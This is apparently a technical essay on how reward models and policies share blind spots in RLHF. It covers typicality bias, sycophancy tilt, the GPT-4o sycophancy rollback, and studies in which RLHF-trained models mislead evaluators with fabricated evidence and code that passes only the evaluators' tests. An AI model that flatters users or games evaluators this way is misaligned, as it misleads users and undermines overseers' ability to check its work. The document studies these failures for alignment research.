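Suppose developers trained a reward model from scratch, with no inherited weights. It could still learn to score likely text higher if the raters prefer such text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tendency in preference data typicality bias, and model it as

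r(y) = u(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε.

Here u is the answer's true utility, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers. The log-likelihood comes from a base model, which Zhang and colleagues also use as the reference policy.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more likely answer also had the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 with likelihoods from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. For Llama, a one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's likelihood corresponded to 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

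Five base models showed the same pattern on four other datasets, giving the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. These tests did not hold correctness constant, so part of the excess over 50% may arise because better answers are also more likely. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters.

**What the bias does to the policy.** The consequences follow from the formula for the optimal policy:

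1. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).
2. Substituting the model of the score gives π_ref(y) × exp(u(y)/β) × exp(α log π_ref(y)/β). The noise term is the same for every answer and drops out.
3. Since exp(α log π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, the two factors of π_ref combine:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

In the optimal policy, the reference policy's likelihood has an exponent of 1 + α/β, where the 1 comes from the KL penalty and the α/β comes from typicality bias in the labels. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is twice as likely as the other under the reference policy. Without typicality bias, the optimal policy keeps the odds at 2:1. If α = β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 4:1. If α = 3β, the exponent is 4 and the odds become 16:1.

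A weaker KL penalty makes this worse, because β appears in the denominator. For the rarer answer to become as common as the other, its utility must be higher by (α + β) × log 2. This requirement shrinks toward zero with β if α = 0, but if α is above zero, it never falls below α × log 2, because changing β doesn't remove a preference that is part of the score.

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to explain mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few answers. When they asked a chat model directly for the name of a US state, it said California 95% of the time. Many jokes, stories or state names are equally good answers, so typicality can determine which one the model gives.

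**How large is the effect?** The estimates of α need rescaling before they go into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, and odds of 2:1 become only 2.04:1. At β = 0.001, the exponent is 3.9, and the same odds become about 14:1.

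A small exponent can still matter for a whole class of answers. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are in a familiar style that makes them one standard deviation more predictable, or about 0.6 per token. By the HelpSteer estimate, these answers score about 0.35 higher than equally good answers in other styles. The odds rule then multiplies the odds of the familiar style by 1.42 at β = 1 and by 33 at β = 0.1.

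Part of α is also probably not bias. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable and more helpful. If so, part of the model's typicality bias term belongs in the true utility.

### Is the KL penalty to blame instead?

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the training objective. They show that even with a perfect reward model, which reproduces exactly how often people prefer each answer, the KL penalty passes the reference policy's bias on to the trained policy.

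In their example, a population prefers apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the trained model favors apples by 90% to 10%. The log-odds formula gives two ways to get these numbers. A 70–30 preference means a score gap of 0.85. At β = 1, the policy reaches 90–10 if the reference policy already favors apples by 79% to 21%. If the reference policy is neutral, it does so when β is about 0.39. As β approaches zero, the minority answer disappears, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

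To match the raters' proportions, one method replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), so its odds of giving one answer over another equal the odds that people prefer that answer, and the reference policy no longer affects them. This objective would also reward variety among meaningless strings, so the practical version applies only to text that resembles natural language. In experiments with two language models, it reduced a measure of the mismatch between policy and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 in one and from 1.16 to 0.68 in the other.

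Xiao's and Zhang's explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the exponent 1 + α/β. If people are indifferent between two answers and the reference odds are 2:1, the KL penalty keeps the odds at 2:1 instead of letting them become even, and typicality bias can raise them further. Removing the KL penalty would leave the bias in the labels, and the reference policy's preference would remain even if the labels were unbiased.

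Preserving minority preferences makes sense for a choice between apples and oranges, but it can be unsafe when the minority prefers a harmful answer, such as dangerous drug advice. If 30% of raters choose such an answer over the only alternative, a policy that matches their preferences gives it 30% of the time. Standard RLHF with a small β would nearly eliminate it.

**Does preference training make models favor predictable text?** If labels favor predictable text, models trained on them should favor it when they judge other models' answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used versions from each training stage, including the base model, the supervised fine-tuned model and the model after DPO. Each version wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

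Training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured by a base model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than those from the base version, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. Nearly all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference comparisons, and DPO then made the stories slightly less predictable by this measure. Typicality bias in preference labels therefore can't be the main reason for the drop in these two families. But measured by each family's own trained model, the stories were more predictable after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training had some effect on style.

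Training changed the judging very little. When asked which story was better, no trained version was even one percentage point more likely than its base version to choose the more predictable story, according to the best estimates. The data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for pairs that differ widely in predictability.

In the HelpSteer ratings, α is 0.57, so one extra unit of log-likelihood per token raises the chance of a higher rating by about 14 percentage points when the answers are otherwise evenly matched. For the trained judges, the largest increase compatible with the data is about 7 percentage points per unit. So if training passed on the raters' preference for likelier text, it probably passed on less than half of it. The texts differ, however, since HelpSteer contains answers to user requests and the judges evaluated fiction.

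This result weakens the case that typicality bias spreads through preference training, but it doesn't refute the bias itself. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested language models that choose between "A" and "B", not reward models trained to predict human choices. They also measured the change from the base version, and the OLMo-2 base model already favored predictable stories by about 2.5 points on an average pair. A reward model could inherit such a preference without any further training. Their analysis held story length constant, but the HelpSteer estimate from equally correct pairs did not, so a preference for longer answers may account for part of α. But every pair in their study compared stories from different training stages, which makes it hard to separate a preference for predictable text from a preference for a particular stage's output.

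### Harms that are missing from the data

The third cause is a lack of comparisons that depend on the harm, which can happen for several reasons. Without such comparisons, a reward model doesn't learn about the harm, even if it has no bias toward likely text.

The training prompts may never raise the subject. If no prompt in the dataset mentions blood thinners, the training loss contains no term for advice about them, and the reward model's scores for such advice depend on what it inherited from the base model and how it generalises from other topics. This may be why Kumar and colleagues' models did worse on types of harm that were rare in the training data.

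Even when a prompt raises the subject, both answers may contain the same mistake. Suppose a score is the sum of a term for tone and a term for bleeding risk. If both answers recommend ibuprofen, the bleeding-risk term is the same for each and cancels out of the difference between their scores, so the rater's choice provides information only about tone. Sampling both answers from one model makes such pairs more likely, because a mistake the model usually makes will usually appear in both.

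Finally, the two answers may differ in harm while the raters can't tell. Suppose one answer warns about bleeding and the other is a friendly "yes, that's fine". Raters who know the risk always choose the warning, and 60% of the others choose the friendlier answer. A reward model that fits these choices exactly produces the following results:

| Raters who know the risk | Choices in favor of the warning | Score of the warning minus score of "yes" | Odds of "yes" against the warning, after training at β = 0.1 |
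|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 58 times higher |
| 10% | 46% | −0.16 | 5 times higher |
| 25% | 55% | 0.20 | 7 times lower |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 times lower |

If uninformed raters choose the friendly but harmful answer 60% of the time, training reduces that answer only if more than one rater in six knows the risk. Hiring more raters with the same mix of knowledge makes the estimate of the gap between the two answers more precise but doesn't change its sign. Typicality bias can produce that 60% rate. By the HelpSteer estimate, uninformed raters would choose the friendly answer that often if it were more predictable by about 0.7 per token.

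The base model can have the same gap because pretraining text comes largely from people whose knowledge is similar to the raters'. If most people who write about headaches and ibuprofen don't mention blood thinners, a model that predicts their text well will seldom mention blood thinners either. A harm that became known only after both datasets were complete is missing from both. Harm that appears long after the conversation, or that affects someone who never sees the conversation, is also missing unless someone wrote about it or a rater thought of it.

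A reward model can share more of the base model's gaps when AI systems label its training data. Malik and colleagues trained many of their reward models on the Tülu 3 preference data, about 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. Like the base model, GPT-4o got most of its information from pretraining text. It may have far more information about drug interactions than a typical human rater, but its labels are unlikely to reflect a harm that is absent from that text.

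**Gaps can also be false associations.** In the full-vocabulary tests by Christian and colleagues, several reward models gave some of their lowest scores to ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. The researchers think these words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected examples in the preference data. Without enough neutral or positive examples, a reward model cannot learn that the problem was the hostile text and not the mention of the group. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the data.

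A reward model can also score a wrong answer higher even when it has the relevant knowledge. For each of five reward models, Fein and colleagues selected questions on which the model scored the correct option highest, then added a user's incorrect suggestion to the prompt. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. More facts alone would not fix this, since the models already scored the correct option highest without the suggestion.

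**Data and weights compared.** The benchmark results in Malik and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each matters for recognising harm. They trained reward models from five language models on two preference datasets, separately and together. The safety test asks the reward model to pick the one appropriate refusal among four answers to a harmful request, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the accuracy of the best reward model for each combination:

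| Starting model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.3% | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B chat model | 78.4% | 83.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | 86.7% | 92.0% | 89.6% |

Switching from the Tülu data to the Skywork data raised accuracy in recognising harmful requests by 5 to 9 points, although the Skywork set is less than a third as large. With the data fixed, the best and worst starting models differed by 8 to 10 points, so the choice of starting model mattered about as much as the choice of data for this task. The Tülu data gave 8 to 13 points higher accuracy in detecting factual errors, which can also be harmful when someone acts on them.

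These scores don't measure how often a reward model and its policy fail on the same prompts, which would show a shared gap directly. They also leave out harms outside the test, and Malik and colleagues deliberately dropped several contested categories from the safety test. For factual accuracy, they kept an answer's label only when two language models agreed on it, so an error that both models missed would count as correct.

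## What happens when both models favour a harmful answer?

If a reference policy often gives harmful answers and the reward model's scores don't separate them from acceptable ones, training leaves the rate of harmful answers unchanged. If the reward model scores harmful answers higher than acceptable ones, training raises the rate.

Suppose the reference policy gives harmful answers 70% of the time, and half of its harmful answers and half of its acceptable ones are neatly formatted. The reward model scores every neat answer 1 and every untidy one 0, whether or not the answer is harmful. At β = 1, training raises the share of neat answers from 50% to 73%, and the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The harmful rate stays at 70%, because the average of exp(score/β) is the same for harmful and acceptable answers. Raters who compared the trained policy with the reference policy would see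 only better formatting.

For a case in which harmful answers score higher, take the three-answer example from earlier and change the scores. The reward model has now learned that raters dislike refusals, but not that one of the other two answers is harmful:

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.70 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
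| Refusal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Safe and helpful | 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The harmful answer gains mostly at the expense of the safe refusal. The harmful and helpful answers have the same score, so the odds stay at 14 to 1 in favour of the harmful one for every β. As β approaches zero, the harmful rate approaches 93%. The KL penalty does little to stop this because the harmful answer is already common. A policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence of only 0.36.

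### From rater bias to reward tilt

Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, is a well-studied case, and researchers can often check the belief against known facts. Shapira and colleagues trace it from the raters' choices to the trained policy. In one of their examples, a user suggests that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and some answers agree while others correct the user. Only a pair with one answer of each kind shows whether raters favor agreement over correction.

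For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs that the reference policy would produce. If raters pick agreement 60% of the time in every pair, the average is 0.41. This average equals the reward tilt when the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model fits them perfectly. In that case, each pair's log-odds equal the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score, and averaging over pairs gives the difference between the average scores of the two kinds of answer.

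By the odds rule, if scores don't vary within each group, a tilt of 0.41 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 58 at β = 0.1.

Real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is then at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error of the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22, so a 60% preference for agreement still guarantees a positive tilt.

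The tilt can be negative even when raters usually pick agreement. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are subtle, and raters pick them over a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are gross flattery, which raters pick only 2% of the time. Overall, raters pick agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the tilt is −0.02 because they reject gross flattery so strongly. If all the corrections score the same, the odds of agreement still rise by 35% at β = 1, because training removes most of the gross flattery and makes subtle agreement more common.

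Raters may favor agreement with the user because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

### How biased are the comparisons?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for 23 features, then predicted the human choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Even a shift from 50% to 56%, however, corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which multiplies the odds by 11 at β = 0.1.

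Agreement is often the right response, however, because the user is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade about 42,000 interactions from three preference datasets for the validity of the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment draws its raters from five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

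| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore appropriate, and saying that people reward flattery oversimplifies it. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, which has the largest margin for invalid moral claims in the table. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. Raters also weren't consistently more careful when more was at stake. The margin fell from 12.5% for low-stakes claims to 2.9% for high-stakes claims in HH-RLHF, but rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena.

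Appropriate agreement in the training data can also produce a harmful tilt toward agreement, if the reward model can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Suppose 80% of the users in a dataset are right, and raters with no bias toward agreement pick the better answer 90% of the time, whether that answer agrees with a user who is right or corrects one who is wrong. They then pick agreement in 74% of the pairs. Such a reward model can only fit that average, so it scores agreement 1.05 higher on every prompt, including those where the user is wrong.

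Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. Shapira and colleagues exclude it from their theory by assuming that the reward model can fit each prompt separately.

### Does the tilt predict behaviour?

To measure the tilt, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

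The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no safer in this respect.

The 30 to 40% figure is only an approximate measure of harmful tilt. The two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. In one of their prompt templates, the user also suggests the correct answer. If the figure includes such prompts, some of the positive tilt is appropriate.

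They then divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from another model. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt. Some match is unsurprising, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the tilt was measured on answers written under instructions, and its sign still predicted whether agreement would rise or fall for answers that a different model gave without those instructions. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned version.

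An average over all prompts can hide this split. Suppose a policy agrees with false beliefs half the time, and the tilt is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest. At β = 0.1, average agreement falls from 50% to 35%, but agreement on the positive-tilt prompts rises to 99%.

Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. When the researchers added an explicit request for truthfulness to the dialogue that the preference model scored, best-of-N gave more truthful answers. The preference model therefore contained some information relevant to truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

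Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related mechanism in actual reinforcement learning, with an AI judge instead of a reward model. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make the judge favour agreement. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is modest, given that they had selected the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

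### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, it is

λ = max(0, β × log(m_agree / m_correct)),

where m_agree and m_correct are the averages of exp(score/β) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting λ from the agreeing answers' scores makes the two averages equal, so the odds of agreement stay at their starting value. If the averages already favor correction, λ is zero. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy, the result has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum. In that sense, it is the smallest change that prevents sycophancy from increasing.

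The same formula works for other harms. In the three-answer example with scores of 1, 0 and 1, λ is 0.75 at β = 1. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 83% back to 70%, and that of the helpful answer rises to 11%.

The penalty therefore removes only the increase caused by training and leaves the reference policy's own 70%. Reducing the harmful rate to 1% would take a penalty of 6.2.

A separate λ for each prompt would take too many resources, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using one λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This prevents the average rate of agreement from rising, though agreement can still increase on some prompts.

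Either version needs a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with the user's belief, such as an AI judge, a small classifier or a linear probe (a simple classifier that works on a network's internal activations). Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support that belief just by leaving things out. Any detector will therefore make mistakes, and training against it may produce answers that exploit them. The penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false, and that knowledge is missing for a harm that neither model detects.

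Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. An earlier paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), combined a probe's sycophancy score with the original reward, giving the original reward more weight. This reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. But best-of-N doesn't change the model, so the experiment can't show whether a policy trained on the combined score would learn to evade the probe.

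### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began a full rollback on April 28. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

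When developers combine reward signals in a weighted sum, the tilts add up with the same weights. Suppose the primary signal has a tilt of −1 and the user ratings have a tilt of +1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.6, and training reduces sycophancy. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the total is +0.2, and training increases it. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't give the real weights or tilts.

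OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in small A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI launched the update because users responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

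Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with employees that users in the A/B tests were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI released. They also report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to validate users and set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

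The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured whether users liked the answers. A user who enjoys flattery can give it a thumbs-up during training and prefer the more flattering version in a test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias when users rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do.

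Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version that OpenAI rolled back to was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died, but they do not attribute these cases to the April update alone.

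### Wrong answers that convince people

An answer can also win approval by being persuasive, without agreeing with anything the user believes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this with 7-billion-parameter models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers trained the models with PPO and had people judge outputs from before and after training, giving them three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program.

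For the passages, the reward came from a model trained either on human judgements of similar arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, it depended on passing the two simplest tests, since the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
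|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

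The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its fabricated evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's passed all of the evaluator's tests.

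Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the set-up (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, ICLR Blogposts). The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's judgement, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained models repeated one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. For the programming tasks, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

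Chandna and colleagues then repeated the passage task with the general reward. They used the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passage, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. When they restored the missing-information problems but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

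According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. But the original paper did not describe these restrictions and presented the experiment as ordinary RLHF. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence of a gap shared by the policy and the reward model, since neither had the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training could still make the arguments sound better. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, but each wrong answer became more likely to convince someone, so harm can increase even if harmful answers don't become more frequent.

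*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination in another experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the highest satisfaction rating, and on one benchmark all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more common. These included unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

### Why the failure is quiet

Developers usually watch the reward score, the KL divergence and samples of the model's text. The three-answer example at β = 1 shows how little these reveal when both models favor a harmful answer:

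| Measure | Harmful answer scores lowest (−2, 0, 1) | Harmful answer ties for highest (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate | 70% → 20% | 70% → 83% |
| Average score | −1.35 → −0.11 | 0.75 → 0.89 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Average log-likelihood under the reference policy | −0.75 → −1.64 | −0.75 → −0.63 |

The average score rises in both runs. The run that corrects the harm has ten times the KL divergence of the other, and its answers become less typical of the reference policy. The run that increases the harm stays close to the reference policy and gives more typical answers. A developer who looked for large or strange changes would therefore be more likely to investigate the run that corrects the harm.

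A gold reward doesn't help detect the harm if it comes from raters who also approve of the harmful answer, because it then rises along with the reward model's score.

Reading samples has the same weakness. Wen and colleagues point out that developers can also find a wrong answer convincing. The team also tested an automatic detector, a probe modelled on one that had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly. It did little better than chance on the outputs of their RLHF-trained model.

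Users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update within days because it was so obvious. They would have more trouble noticing the harm in a friendly "yes, that's fine" to a question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The user can give that answer a thumbs-up before any bleeding starts.

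## Can disagreement between the two models show where human feedback is needed?

People can review only a small share of a model's answers, so developers need a way to choose which ones. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending reviewers the prompts on which likelihood and reward-model score conflict. Neither number requires a new human label, so developers can search a whole training set for conflicts and pay reviewers only for the prompts they find.

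### What a conflict can mean

According to Liu and colleagues, a conflict has two possible causes. The models may have complementary knowledge, meaning that one of them learned about the subject in training and the other did not. Or both may be ignorant of the subject, in which case both numbers depend on other features of the answers. Either kind of conflict can run in two directions, which gives four types:

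| Which model learned about the subject? | High likelihood, low score | Low likelihood, high score |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | A harmful answer that the reward model rightly scores low, or a safe one that it wrongly scores low | A safe answer that the policy seldom gives, or a harmful one that the reward model overrates |
| Neither | The low score says little about whether the answer is harmful | The high score says little about whether the answer is safe |

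One example of shared ignorance is in the harm category "endangering national security", which was new to both models. The policy gave a harmless answer a high likelihood, but the reward model scored it low, so training would have made that answer less likely. Another example in the paper is a harmful answer about sexual exploitation.

Liu and colleagues argue that when the two models disagree, often neither has learned about the subject. But two models that never learned about a subject can also agree, by chance or because both respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as fluent writing. So a prompt is worth checking when the models disagree, and their agreement is only weak evidence that it is safe.

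Disagreement between two models is a reliable sign of error when both are trained to predict the same thing. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) introduces *co-testing*, which trains two classifiers on different features of the same examples. One might classify a web page by its own text and the other by the text of links to it. If they predict different labels, at least one is wrong, so a human label for that page always corrects a mistake. Likelihood and reward-model score don't predict the same thing, so they can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a correct answer in unusual wording should have a low likelihood and a high score.

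### Two measures of conflict

Likelihoods and scores have different units, so Liu and colleagues standardise both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) of an answer y is the absolute difference between the results:

PACS(y) = | (r(y) − mean of r) / SD of r − (log π(y) − mean of log π) / SD of log π |.

Here π is the policy at the start of training, and the "proxy" in the name is the reward model.

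The other measure uses only the order of a prompt's answers. It is the number of answer pairs that likelihood and score rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Liu and colleagues call this the Kendall-Tau Distance, but it is Kendall's rank correlation. It equals 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other, so a lower value means more conflict.

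Four invented answers to one prompt show how the measures work. Their log-likelihoods have a mean of −115 and a standard deviation of 11.2:

| Answer | Log-likelihood | Standardised | Score, same order | PACS | Score, reversed | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 1.34 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 2.68 |
| B | −110 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.89 |
| C | −120 | −0.45 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| D | −130 | −1.34 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 2.68 |
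| Mean PACS | | | | 0 | | 1.79 |
| Rank correlation | | | | 1 | | −1 |

If only A and B trade scores, the mean PACS is 0.45 and the rank correlation is 0.67.

The log-likelihoods in the paper appear to be totals for whole answers, with no correction for length. The harmless answer in the national-security example has about 90 words and a log-likelihood of −288.25, which is far too low for a per-token average. A reward model that prefers long answers will then conflict with almost any policy. Suppose answers A to D have 100, 110, 120 and 130 tokens, and every token has a log-likelihood of −1. The four answers are equally likely per token, but a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores produces the reversed column. The prompt then goes to reviewers with a mean PACS of 1.79, although the models disagree only about length.

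One can argue for the raw total because it appears in the formula for the optimal policy. Conflict between the two models over length also affects training, though it has little to do with harm.

### From conflicts to new feedback

The selection method has the name Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS). One round works as follows:

1. For each training prompt, sample N answers from the policy and compute the rank correlation between their likelihoods and scores.
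2. If the correlation is below a threshold, compute the PACS of each answer.
3. If the mean PACS is above a second threshold, δ, add the prompt and all N answers to the review set.
4. If the set exceeds the feedback budget, keep the prompts with the highest mean PACS.
5. Collect feedback on the set and fine-tune the reward model on it.
6. Train the policy with PPO against the improved reward model, using the full set of training prompts.

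The improved models can then go through another round, until the budget runs out or no prompt exceeds the thresholds.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness. For safety, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, which sorts its examples into 19 categories of harm. They fine-tuned a policy, Pythia-6.9B, on seven categories and trained the reward model, built from the smaller Pythia-1B, on eight. The two models shared one category. If the eight include that category, five of the 19 were new to both models. For helpfulness, they trained the policy and the reward model each on 30% of the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

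They sampled eight answers per prompt, ran a single round and set no limit on the feedback budget. The feedback came from a "gold" model or from GPT-4o. For safety, the gold model was one that had trained on all of PKU-SafeRLHF and gives each answer a cost, where lower is safer. For helpfulness, it was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, where higher is better. For comparison, they also collected feedback on equally many randomly chosen prompt–answer pairs. The gold model then graded the trained policies on held-out prompts:

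| Task and threshold δ | Random, gold feedback | Conflict, gold feedback | Random, GPT-4o feedback | Conflict, GPT-4o feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cost, 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Safety cost, 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| Safety cost, 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness, 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
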